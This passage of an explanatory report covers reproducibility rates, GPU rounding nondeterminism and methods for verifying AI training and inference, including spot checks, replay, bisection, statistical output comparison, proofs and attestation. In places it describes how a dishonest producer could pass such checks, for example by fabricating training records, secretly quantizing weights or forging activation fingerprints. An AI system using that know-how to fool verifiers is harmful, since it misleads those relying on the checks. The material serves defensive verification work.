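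A field's habit of keeping good packages also doesn't seem to guarantee that its findings will hold elsewhere. Economics had nearly the highest reproducibility, 0.70, but the lowest estimated replicability, 0.43. Education had the highest replicability, 0.63, and the lowest reproducibility, 0.25, though its figures rest on few studies, with only nine papers in the reproducibility tests. SCORE's third study tested robustness, which is distinct from both measures, and 74% of the independent reanalyses reached the original conclusion, according to the Center for Open Science.

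The measured pass rates also limit how much a reader can learn from a pass, even though nobody knows which of the claims are true. In the previous section's notation, her confidence after a pass is *pa* divided by the share of all packages that pass. Since *a* can't exceed 1, her confidence can't exceed *p* divided by that share. When SCORE's analysts had data and code, 91% of papers passed at least approximately. A pass could therefore multiply her confidence by at most 1/0.91, or about 1.1, which would raise it from 0.50 to no more than 0.55. This assumes that the claim is typical of those in the papers and that her starting confidence matches the share of those claims that are true.

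When analysts had to rebuild the dataset, only 38% passed, so the limit on how much a pass can raise a claim's probability is much higher, a factor of about 2.6. A successful reconstruction may be stronger evidence because it repeats more of the work independently. The actual increase may still be far below that limit, since many true claims presumably failed because they were poorly documented.

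### Whether sharing requirements cause the improvement

Sharing has become much more common in the fields these studies cover. Brodeur and colleagues sampled articles from their 12 journals and found that 59% of those from 2014 had a package, compared with close to 90% of those from 2021 to 2023. They recorded only whether the files existed and did not run the code in this sample. In journals that appointed a data editor, much of the rise came in the first year after the appointment. Among the 62 journals in the SCORE study, the share that required data sharing rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in mid-2025, and the share that reran results before publication rose from 3% to 19%.

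Xu and Yang estimate that the proportion of fully reproducible papers in the three journals they studied rose from 29.6% to 79.8% after the journals adopted transparency policies in 2015 and 2016. They credit the policies, especially verification, in which someone runs the package before publication. The timing makes an effect of the policies plausible. Most of the earlier failures were caused by missing packages, which a journal can reduce by refusing to publish a paper without one.

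The evidence for verification specifically is weaker. The *American Journal of Political Science* has used outside verifiers since 2015, and 84% of its later papers reproduced. The *Journal of Politics* began verification only around 2021, yet its rate for the whole period after 2015 was 81%. The third journal, the *American Political Science Review*, reached 73%. Xu and Yang attribute its lag to late verification, but Brodeur and colleagues list it among the journals that do not verify papers.

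Miske and colleagues found that, among papers that analysts could test, 71% reproduced precisely in journals that required data sharing, 72% in journals that required both data and code, and 65% in journals that required both and also checked reproducibility. The rate was 40% in journals with none of these policies. The comparison was exploratory, and any effect of the policies is hard to separate from differences between fields. By 2018, 78% of the economics and political science journals had at least one such policy, compared with 7% of the others. Economists and political scientists might have produced more reproducible work even without these policies, because of their training or the kinds of data they use.

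None of these studies assigned a package requirement at random, so they don't show how much requiring a package improves the analysis inside it. Careful authors may prefer journals that check. A requirement may also lead authors to tidy their files without correcting a duplicated observation or a poor comparison group. Miske and colleagues suggest that a burdensome policy could lower the reproducibility rate if authors respond by submitting packages that nobody else can use. A journal could measure the effect by randomly choosing which accepted papers must supply a package, then having experts check the analyses in both groups for errors.

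## Measurements of how results vary between hardware and runs

The large rerun studies used different standards of agreement. SCORE's analysts accepted an effect within 15% of the published one, while Xu and Yang's workflow checked whether coefficients matched to the last printed digit. To choose between these standards, a checker needs to know how much a correct rerun can vary.

Variation between runs of the same program on the same input, or nondeterminism, has three common sources. The program may draw random numbers without a fixed seed. The computer may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Or the program may call a language model on a company's servers, and the company may update or withdraw that model. (An AI agent that redoes the whole analysis may also choose a different method, but then it is running a different analysis.)

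Unset seeds are the easiest problem to fix, since the producer can set one. The number may still depend on which seed was chosen, though, because another might have given 3.8 instead of 4.2. The official can check this by running the package with several different seeds.

### Why the order of addition matters

Most statistical software stores numbers in double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits. The numbers 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have no exact binary form, so the computer stores nearby values and rounds after each addition. As a result:

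(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

Rounding can matter more when large numbers cancel. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because 0.1 is too small to change the rounded sum. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to the true sum of zero.

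Parallel computers routinely change the order in which they add numbers. A GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, splits a long sum among its cores and then combines the partial totals. The split depends on the kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on the GPU. Software libraries choose a kernel based on the input size and the GPU model, and a new version of a library may choose a different one.

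AI models also use less precise numbers. The common 16-bit format BF16 keeps 7 bits for the fractional part of a number, compared with 23 in the 32-bit format FP32 and 52 in double precision. In BF16, 1.00012 is rounded to 1.0.

In an ordinary regression, these differences usually disappear when the program rounds its answer to, say, 4.2. They matter when a program amplifies them, for example by branching on which of two nearly equal values is larger, as can happen each time a language model picks a word.

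### Batch size and language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When its temperature setting is 0, it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by giving an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

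A GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order, but this affects the result only if they add to a shared total as they finish, an operation called an atomic add. Language models rarely use atomic adds when generating text. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits each time. Finishing order is nevertheless a common explanation for why results vary, including in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025).

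Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation to batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. Each core can calculate whole sums by itself when there are many requests, but when there are few, the kernel may split each sum across several cores to keep them busy, which changes the order of addition. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The team wrote kernels that add in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 texts generated with them were identical.

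Yuan and colleagues measured how such differences affect test scores. They ran four models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems across the 12 combinations.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
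| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The two DeepSeek models reason at length before answering, which gives a small difference more chances to change a token. In one example, the most likely tokens were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91% in one run, and "have" at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64% in another. AIME'24 also has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. If a paper claims a 5-point improvement on this test from one run per model, someone who checks it on different GPUs might find no improvement, even though the authors reported their result honestly. Yuan and colleagues tested small models and warn that much larger ones may behave differently.

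An average score can hide much of this variation. On MATH500 in BF16, more than 90% of the first model's responses differed between configurations, but its accuracy varied by only about one point. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) makes the same argument about diffusion language models, which generate text by a different method. A checker who compares only average scores may therefore miss changes in individual answers, and those changes matter if a later step of the analysis uses the answers.

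Small numerical differences can also affect training. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. The software that generated the answers and the software that updated the model calculated slightly different probabilities for the same text. Without a correction for this mismatch, the model's reward collapsed partway through training. Training went smoothly when the team either applied a standard statistical correction or made the two calculations identical, so exact agreement was not essential.

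### GPU generation and library version

In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how several NVIDIA GPUs add numbers by giving them specially designed sums. For example, they summed a very small number and two large numbers that cancel each other out. Whether the small number survived in the result showed which terms the chip added together and how many bits it kept. They found that the A100's generation adds eight products to a running total and then adds the next eight. The newer H100's generation adds all 16 at once and keeps one more bit, so the same multiplication can round differently on the two chips.

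They then wrote a program that imitates each chip on an ordinary processor. It matched the GPUs bit for bit on 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices, but they have not yet used it to run a complete model. They also give a four-term sum that should equal 0.002, for which an A100 returned 0.0020 and an L40S returned 0. They report that these two generations add in the same way, so the difference may come from the surrounding software rather than the chips.

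*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) comes closer to reproducing a whole model. Cankaya ran unmodified software on rented NVIDIA GPUs and got bit-identical results whenever he fixed five things: the GPU model, the software versions, the AI model's weights, how the AI model was divided among GPUs, and the batch size. Results were also identical across different physical cards of the same GPU model. The exceptions were some AI models with weights compressed to integers, whose kernels used atomic adds.

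Cankaya also built an emulator that runs on a CPU and predicts a GPU's rounding. For one of the two main components of a small Qwen model, its predictions were exactly right on the A100, L40, L40S and H100 GPUs. For the other, attention, it matched all 71 million values compared at a length of 4,000 tokens.

Upgrading CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs, from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed a model's internal values by 1–5%, but upgrading from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on an A100 GPU. A container image normally fixes the CUDA version, but the producer has to record the GPU model and batch size separately.

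With this information, a checker needn't accept "GPU noise" as an explanation for a discrepancy. If she recreates the recorded conditions and no kernel uses atomic adds, the discrepancy should disappear. Cankaya tested only models generating text on NVIDIA hardware. Training uses atomic adds more often, so the same record may not be enough to reproduce a trained model.

### A conventional pipeline: measuring brains

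Neuroimaging researchers have studied this variation for years on ordinary processors. Their software uses a long series of steps to compute measurements such as cortical thickness from an MRI scan, and a rounding difference in an early step can grow in later ones. *The Effects of FreeSurfer Version, Workstation Type, and Macintosh Operating System Version* compared measurements from three versions of FreeSurfer, a widely used program, on two makes of workstation and two versions of the Macintosh operating system. One version of FreeSurfer contained random steps, so its results could differ from randomness as well as rounding.

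A producer can estimate this variation without owning several computers. In Monte Carlo arithmetic, the computer adds tiny random errors to its calculations, and the researcher repeats the analysis to see how much the results vary. *Accurate simulation of operating system updates in neuroimaging using Monte-Carlo arithmetic* (2021) applied such errors to mathematical library functions in the processing software of the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans. The resulting variation closely matched that caused by real operating-system updates.

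The amount of variation depends on the software and the data. *Comparing Perturbation Models for Evaluating Stability of Neuroimaging Pipelines* (2019) found that even a fairly simple pipeline for mapping connections in the brain was sensitive to tiny errors. *Numerical Uncertainty in Linear Registration* (2025) found that programs for aligning a scan with a standard brain differed greatly in stability. Results also varied more for scans that failed quality control, so a result that shifts from run to run may indicate bad data.

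Whether the variation threatens a claim depends on the size of the effect. The same error in cortical thickness might be harmless in a study of a large difference between groups but serious in a study of a small one. Chatelain (2026), in *New preprint (bioRxiv 2026)*, describes the Numerical-Population Variability Ratio, which he and his colleagues use to assess how much numerical noise could influence reported group differences in studies of Parkinson's disease.

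### Storing the outputs of remote models

When a program calls a remote language model, the user usually can't see or control the batch size or the hardware. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* reports that an AI auditor flagged an average of 10.7% of 110 defective programs per reading, but flagged 30.0% at least once in eight readings. Repeating a reading would therefore probably produce a different list of flagged programs. Another model, set to temperature 0, changed its verdict on only three of the 110 programs, but the two models differ in other ways, so temperature may not explain the whole difference.

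The usual remedy is to store the model's responses, as with the trainees' occupation categories, and start the rerun from them. For each call, the producer should keep the exact prompt, the model's name and version, the date, the settings and the unedited response.

The auditor study's planned package works in two stages. One command rebuilds the figures from stored counts and ratings without calling a model or using the internet. The paper reports that this command worked on a fresh copy of the repository with the developer's home directory unavailable. Analysis code can regenerate the counts and ratings from the raw responses, which are kept in a separate archive, so a checker can check the figures with the repository alone but also needs the archive to check the counting.

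Neither lets her confirm that the model gave those responses, or that the producer didn't ask several times and keep the best ones. Anything the producer didn't save may also be lost for good. In the auditor study, the written findings survive for only one reading, so nobody can now work out how often the eight readings together identified the actual fault rather than flagging a defective program for the wrong reason.

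If the model is still available, the checker can resend it a sample of the prompts. Suppose the job-training package stores categories for 5,000 occupations, and the checker resubmits 200. If 190 come back with the same category, about 5% of the categories are unstable. She or the producer can then change a random 5% of the stored categories, rerun the rest of the analysis and see how much the 4.2 result changes.

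### Choosing a tolerance

A checker can require bit-identical results, accept any difference below a numerical bound, or repeat the analysis with many seeds and test whether the original and new results have similar distributions.

| Standard | Where it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | Deterministic code in the same environment, including code that reads stored responses | Rejects an honest run on different hardware |
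| Numerical bound | The same analysis on different hardware or with different library versions | Accepts a changed conclusion if the bound is too wide |
| Agreement in distribution | Analyses with random steps or repeated model calls | Accepts almost anything if there are too few runs |

Suppose the official will renew the job-training scheme only if it raised earnings by at least 4.0%. The package's result is 4.2031%. An honest rerun on another processor gives 4.2030%, which fails a requirement of identical output. A third run, using a newer library that treats missing wages differently, gives 3.9%. That result would reverse the official's decision, but it is within SCORE's 15% tolerance.

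The tolerance should be larger than the variation between honest reruns and smaller than the change that would alter the conclusion. If runs on several machines differ by at most 0.001, a tolerance of 0.01 would accept the 4.2030 and reject the 3.9. If honest runs differed by more than 0.2, no tolerance could accept all of them and still reject every result that would alter the conclusion, so one run couldn't settle the official's question.

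For an analysis with random steps, the producer might report a mean of 4.2 over 20 seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the checker also runs 20 seeds and gets the same spread, the standard error of the difference between the two means is 0.3 × √(2/20), or about 0.09. A mean of 4.1 would be unremarkable, but a mean of 3.9 would be more than three standard errors away and would need an explanation. With two seeds each, the standard error would be 0.3, and 3.9 would look compatible with 4.2. It is therefore important to fix both the number of runs and the tolerance in advance.

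The choice of threshold can determine whether a finding counts as stable or reproduced. *A Scientific Claim Stability Framework for Evaluating MRI Morphometry Pipelines* (2026) compared the findings of two brain-measurement programs, FreeSurfer 8 and FastSurfer, on the same people. The eight comparisons included differences between healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease. Three of the eight were stable under a permissive threshold, and none were under the study's main threshold or stricter ones. Changing the program tests robustness more than reproducibility, but whether a rerun counts as a match can depend on the threshold in the same way. Tolerances can also be too tight. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites an expert review of SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, which found tolerances that rejected correct solutions.

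For language models, a checker can apply a numerical bound to token probabilities instead of comparing texts. The probabilities can reveal a small difference before it changes any words, whereas two texts may diverge completely after a trivial difference in rounding. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measures how these probabilities vary on four types of processor. Some verification protocols also include a tolerance for numerical error.

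### The cost of deterministic settings

Fixing the seed and the number of processor threads adds almost no time to a regression on a laptop, but making an AI model deterministic can slow it substantially. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short responses from an 8-billion-parameter model, which took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel. The team had made little effort to optimise its code, and others have since developed the approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding it to SGLang, a program for running language models. Cankaya notes that DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the deterministic kernels in its V4 models.

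Yuan and colleagues report that using FP32 throughout doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. They propose storing the weights in 16 bits but calculating in 32, which used 34% less memory than full FP32 and left fewer than 3.4% of responses different between configurations. They also suggest that researchers with enough computing resources run the model many times with random sampling and report the average with error bars. On AIME'24, averaging 64 runs instead of 16 cut the first DeepSeek model's variation between configurations in BF16 from 1.7 points to 0.4.

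Avoiding atomic adds in training can require extra arithmetic. Thinking Machines Lab mentions a widely used version of one training step that does 40% more calculation to avoid them.

Cankaya's approach requires very little work from the producer, who only has to record the batch size at each step. The burden falls on the checker, who needs either the same type of GPU or an emulator. Badash and colleagues' program took between 41 and 53 seconds on an Apple processor to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, and a single pass through a language model can involve hundreds of multiplications of various sizes. A checker might be able to repeat a few responses this way, but not a large study.

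## Checking an expensive computation without repeating all of it

A regression on a few thousand trainees takes seconds to rerun, so the official can repeat it. But suppose the producer spent three weeks training a language model to sort the trainees' former jobs into categories, and the 4.2% depends on those categories. Repeating the training would take as much time and computation as the first run.

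Some results are much easier to check than to produce. No existing computer can find the two large prime factors of a suitably chosen 600-digit number, but anyone with a laptop can multiply two proposed factors and see whether they give that number. Matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models, is also easier to check than to perform.

### Freivalds' test for a matrix product

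Suppose the producer claims that *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, where each is a table of *n* by *n* numbers. Computing *AB* by the ordinary method takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the claim with a number of multiplications proportional to *n*². Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, describe the procedure:

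1. Make a list *ω* of *n* zeros and ones, choosing each at random with equal probability.
2. Multiply *B* by *ω*, then multiply *A* by the result. This gives *A*(*Bω*).
3. Multiply *C* by *ω*.
4. Accept *C* if the two answers match, and reject it if they differ.

The checker multiplies a table by a list three times instead of multiplying two tables together. This takes about 3*n*² multiplications. If *n* is 10,000, one trial takes 300 million multiplications, while the full product takes a trillion.

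A correct product always passes, but a wrong one can also pass. Suppose *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). Their product has rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but the producer reports *C* with rows (4, 4) and (10, 9). If *ω* is (1, 1), then *A*(*Bω*) is (8, 18) and *Cω* is (8, 19), so the checker rejects *C*. If *ω* is (1, 0), both are (4, 10) and the checker accepts *C*, because the error is in the second column, which is multiplied by zero.

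A wrong product passes a single trial with probability at most one half. If an entry of *C* is wrong, one number in *ω* multiplies that entry's column. With the other numbers in *ω* held fixed, changing this number from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two answers, so they can agree for at most one of the two values. The probability that a wrong product passes 20 independent trials is therefore at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. For *n* = 10,000, the 20 trials together take less than 1% of the work of multiplying the tables.

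The checker must choose *ω* after the producer has fixed *C*. If the producer knew the checker would use (1, 0), he could put anything in the second column without being caught. Fixed checks can also miss accidental errors. Ji and colleagues give an example in which an older method, which compares row and column sums, misses a fault that swapped two columns.

Rounding complicates the test. The two calculations add numbers in a different order, so *A*(*Bω*) and *Cω* may differ slightly even if *C* is right. The checker therefore needs a tolerance, and a small error can hide within it. Ji and colleagues replace the zeros and ones with random numbers from a normal distribution. In exact arithmetic, a wrong product then passes with probability zero. With a rounding tolerance of *ε*, it passes with probability at most

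2Φ(*ε*/*σ*) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *σ* measures the size of the error in *C*. If the tolerance is a hundredth of the error, a wrong product passes less than 1% of the time. If the two are equal, it can pass about 68% of the time.

Whole-number arithmetic avoids the problem. *Maverick* (2026) describes the test over a finite field, such as whole numbers that wrap around at a prime. If the checker draws the entries of *ω* from the whole field, a wrong product passes with probability at most one divided by the size of the field. With a prime near two billion, one trial is more reliable than 20 trials with zeros and ones.

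Freivalds' test has limited uses. It saves nothing when the producer multiplied a table by a single list, as *Maverick* points out, because the check takes as much work as the original calculation. The checker also needs *A* and *B*, so she can't apply the test directly to a company's secret model. Other operations may have no such shortcut. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016) notes that verification seems much harder when addition is replaced by taking a minimum and multiplication is replaced by addition, as in some methods for finding shortest routes. A training run also contains a huge number of matrix products with other steps between them, and storing all the products for inspection would be impractical.

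### Spot checks of saved checkpoints

Long computations usually save their state periodically so that they can resume after a crash. In AI training, a saved state, or checkpoint, contains the model's weights and whatever else the program needs to continue. Checkpoints divide the run into segments, so a checker can rerun a segment from its starting checkpoint and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

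If a fraction *f* of the segments is wrong and the checker tests *k* of them at random, the probability that she finds at least one wrong segment is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

| Share of segments that are wrong | 10 checks | 60 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 26% |

Sixty checks have about a 95% chance of finding a fault when 5% of segments are wrong, whether the run has ten thousand segments or a million. If only 0.1% are wrong, sixty checks will probably miss them, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000 checks. Spot checks are therefore likely to catch a producer who skipped much of the training to save money, but unlikely to catch one who altered a single step.

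Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, compared the formula with experiments on small neural networks. They trained each network for only part of the run, fabricated the last 10%, 30% or 50% of the record, and rechecked ten random segments. The formula predicts that at most 35%, 3% and 0.1% of such runs will pass, respectively. The actual pass rates were 31–49%, 2–4% and 0%, depending on the type of network. The 49% was mostly due to chance, since in 21 of the 22 passes behind that figure, none of the ten draws landed on a fabricated segment. In the other pass, the checker drew a segment that was mostly genuine, and its error fell within the tolerance.

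### Why the producer must commit first

If the producer learns which segments the checker will test before handing over the checkpoints, it can pass by computing only those segments correctly. The producer therefore has to commit to every checkpoint before the checker randomly selects segments. It can do this by sending all the files, but they may take up terabytes. It can instead publish a hash of each file, though the list can become long.

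A Merkle tree reduces the list to a single hash. Suppose there are four checkpoints. The producer hashes each to get *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄, then hashes *h*₁ and *h*₂ together to get *h*₁₂, and *h*₃ and *h*₄ together to get *h*₃₄. Hashing *h*₁₂ and *h*₃₄ together gives the root, which the producer publishes. If the checker later draws the third checkpoint, the producer sends that file along with *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. She hashes the file to get *h*₃, hashes *h*₃ with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, and hashes *h*₁₂ with *h*₃₄. If the result matches the published root, she has the file the producer committed to. With 1,024 checkpoints, she needs only ten extra hashes for each file she opens.

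Changing any checkpoint would change the root. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a protocol for auditing fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) by an outside company, relies on this to ensure that any wrong steps are locked in before the random draw. The random numbers should come from a source neither side can predict, such as a public service that publishes them at set times. Nguyen and colleagues add that the guarantee holds only if the draws stay hidden until the producer has committed to the whole run. The checker should also confirm that the segments join up and end at the model the producer submitted.

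A commitment can bind a producer to input data in the same way, but like any hash, it doesn't show that the data are correct.

### Replay of training segments

Researchers have combined these ideas into several families of methods, which differ in their assumptions and in how much computation they require. All of them certify only that a stated program, given stated inputs, produced a stated output. If the training examples label nurses as clerical workers, a model trained exactly as stated will learn that mistake, and the run will still pass every check.

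Proof-of-Learning, introduced in 2021, applied spot checks to AI training. The trainer keeps checkpoints and a record of the data used between them, and a verifier uses these to rerun part of the training. Later researchers showed that dishonest trainers can sometimes pass such checks with less computation than honest training requires.

The verifier has to replay short segments because two honest runs that start from different random weights end at different weights, and both are valid. Over a few steps from the same checkpoint, the results should agree except for rounding. To learn how much rounding to allow, the verifier in Nguyen and colleagues' scheme first trains her own model under the same instructions. She also uses statistics from this run to judge whether the producer's run looks normal. Fabricated runs passed this statistical check because their records copied genuine statistics,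 and they were detected only by the replay.

Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining because it requires training a reference model. Replaying the segments took less than 1.5 seconds. The full method rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs, depending on the type of network. The networks had at most 500,000 parameters, far fewer than a modern language model has. Nguyen and colleagues did not test records forged to pass a replay.

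*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking the fine-tuning of larger models took much less added computation. The trainer commits to checkpoints up to 2,000 steps apart, and a committee replays a random selection of the intervals between them. The check compares gradients, which training uses to adjust each weight, and allows differences within a tolerance set by replaying honest training on ten GPUs. On a Qwen3 language model, the method added 14.3% to the total computation, not counting the work of setting the tolerance. The tolerance rejected less than 0.5% of honest intervals when the training configuration stayed the same, and at most 1.1% when it changed.

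None of the attacks that Su and colleagues tried succeeded, including one by an attacker who knew the rule and kept within the tolerance. But the method is designed to catch only deviations that noticeably change the gradients. It also assumes that most of the committee is honest and that trainers risk losing a deposit large enough to make cheating unprofitable, whereas a research group that gives a package to a government official has usually posted no deposit.

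### Disputes between two parties

A referee with very little computing power can settle a disagreement between two parties who have each run the whole computation. Suppose they agree on the starting point of a million-step program but disagree on its result. The referee asks both for the state after step 500,000. If their answers match, they diverged in the second half; if not, they diverged in the first. Each further question halves the range, so the referee needs about 20 questions to find a single step on which they disagree. The referee then runs that step and sees who is wrong.

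This method, known as bisection, requires at least one honest party to repeat the whole run. The computation must also be deterministic. Otherwise, two honest parties with different GPUs might get different results at the first step because of rounding.

One response is to remove the variation. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe their company's system for running language models so that every run on the same type of GPU produces identical bits. A result becomes final unless somebody challenges it within a fixed period. If somebody does, a committee reruns the entire response and compares the bytes. The response is short enough that bisection is unnecessary. Alves and colleagues argue that one honest checker is enough to detect fraud, but the penalty depends on a committee vote, and they assume that honest members hold at least two thirds of the committee's financial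 stake.

Another response is to allow for rounding one operation at a time. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) narrows a dispute to one operation in the model, such as a single matrix multiplication, by splitting the computation into several parts in each round. It then checks whether the producer's answer lies within an error bound, which can be theoretical or empirical. The theoretical bound follows from the rules of floating-point arithmetic and never rejects an honest calculation, but it has to allow for the worst case. The empirical bound comes from running the model on different GPUs and recording how much each operation varied. For language models and similar networks, the empirical bounds were 100 to 1,000 times tighter.

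Attacks designed to stay within the theoretical bounds changed up to 2.4% of outputs in tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, while none succeeded against the empirical bounds. But applying the empirical bounds requires a committee with an honest majority, whereas anyone can compute the theoretical ones. The system added 0.3% to the model's response time when nobody raised a dispute. This figure excludes the challenger's work, which requires the model's weights and hardware comparable to the producer's.

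All of these systems accept a result if nobody challenges it. An unchallenged result is therefore good evidence only if someone had the means and a reason to check. Few people would rerun an evaluation of a local job-training scheme on their own initiative.

### Statistical comparison of outputs

If the producer used an existing open model to sort the jobs and did no training, the checker may want to know whether the stored categories came from that model. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) test this in *DiFR* by comparing the stored output with what a trusted copy of the model would have written.

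The producer and checker use the same random seed, so each token is almost fully determined. The checker runs the finished text through her copy of the model to see which token it would have produced at each position. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched. Where the tokens differ, the checker measures how much higher her copy scored its own token. Mismatches caused by rounding are usually near-ties, so a large gap suggests that something else has changed. She averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

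In one test, the provider secretly stored the model's weights in 4 bits each, which saves memory but makes the model less accurate. With 300 tokens of output, the method ranked a dishonest batch above an honest one more than 99.9% of the time. Smaller changes were harder to detect. For one model, the effect of raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was difficult to distinguish from normal variation between two types of GPU.

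The producer does no extra work. The checker has to process all the text, but she can process its tokens in parallel, often three to five times as fast as a model generates them. The main requirement is a trusted copy of the model, which rules out most commercial models unless their developer does the checking. The verdict applies to a batch of outputs, so it doesn't certify any individual category.

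Some related methods have the producer send a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values along with the text. Karvonen and colleagues detected the 4-bit weights from two tokens with their version, but they warn that such fingerprints show only that the model could have processed the text. A producer could write the text by hand and then run the model on it to get a valid fingerprint.

### Cryptographic proofs

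A producer can also supply a mathematical proof that the computation was correct, which anyone can check without rerunning it. In a zero-knowledge proof, the checker learns nothing else, so a company can prove what its model did without revealing the weights.

Many of these systems extend the idea behind Freivalds' test. The producer encodes the intermediate values of the computation as polynomials and commits to them. The checker then tests at random points whether the polynomials satisfy the equations required of a correct run. Two different polynomials can agree at only a small fraction of the possible points, so a false step is very unlikely to pass.

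*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the output of a 32-billion-parameter language model. For 4,096 tokens, generating the proof took 92.5 seconds on one GPU, and checking it took 19 seconds on one processor core. Across the models Solberg tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. By his analysis, a false proof has about a 1 in 10³¹ chance of passing, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Sable is intended for open models because it doesn't completely hide the weights.

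The proof applies to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary floating-point results can vary with the hardware. This version's most likely next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. If the producer sorted the jobs into categories with the original model, a proof about the whole-number version would not certify those categories, so the producer would have to use the whole-number version for the analysis.

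FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the model's weights but proves the computation of a whole-number version of the model. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026), an independent researcher, puts FlashProve's proving time at roughly 71 to 93 times as long as a standard server takes to read the same text. Song proposes a less demanding alternative that leaves the original model unchanged and proves only a random sample of its operations. At the default setting, a provider could get almost half of the computation wrong and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would take about 6.6 times as much work per proof, and the same trade-off applies to spot checks of training.

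Proving an entire training run is still impractical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a fairly small image-recognition network, and training can take many thousands of steps. The paper proposes proving how well the finished model performs instead. The trainer commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses test questions, and the trainer proves the model's score on them without revealing the weights. Because the commitment comes first, the trainer can't adjust the model to the questions. In a prototype that covers the main operations, proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. These proofs don't show how the trainer produced the model.

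### Attested hardware and certified runs

Some processors have a protected area designed to stop even the computer's owner from altering it. The chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the code running there. A checker who trusts the chip can then trust that the code ran as written, with far less computation than a cryptographic proof requires. She has to trust the manufacturer's keys and software, and assume that nobody has found a way around the protection. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the policy research organisation RAND, that security features built into AI chips still pose unsolved technical problems when a state is determined to evade them. An ordinary research package faces less capable adversaries.

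Protected areas often have too little memory for a large model. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, solve this by combining attestation with replay. A company fine-tunes a model on its usual machines, divides the work into small blocks that each cover a few layers and a few training steps, and commits to the states at the block boundaries. The customer later picks blocks at random, and a protected processor recomputes them and reports whether the results match the committed states. The customer never sees the weights. Jin and colleagues describe the overhead as modest.

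A trusted third party can also watch the original run and certify it. This differs from the "R" in *Biostatistics*, which certified a rerun. The witness can say that this program, on these data, produced the reported number on a particular day, which is direct evidence of execution identity. This is valuable when nobody can repeat the run, perhaps because the data are confidential or the provider has withdrawn a remote model. But readers have to trust the witness, who may not have seen everything. The logging service that Keita and Homan propose has the same limitation.

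In Nguyen and colleagues' design, the producer posts a full description of a training run to a tamper-evident public record before starting it. A second scientist checks the run afterwards and signs it if it passes. The record also keeps failed runs, so a reader can see how many attempts the producer submitted. It doesn't show how many configurations the producer tried privately before posting one.

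Baker and colleagues discuss equipment that would intercept the data passing between AI chips and check it against the work a developer declared. They consider this a possible way to monitor existing chips but say it needs substantial research. They also point out that confirming a developer followed a technical rule does not show that the rule achieves its purpose.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What a pass supports | Main assumptions | Added cost |
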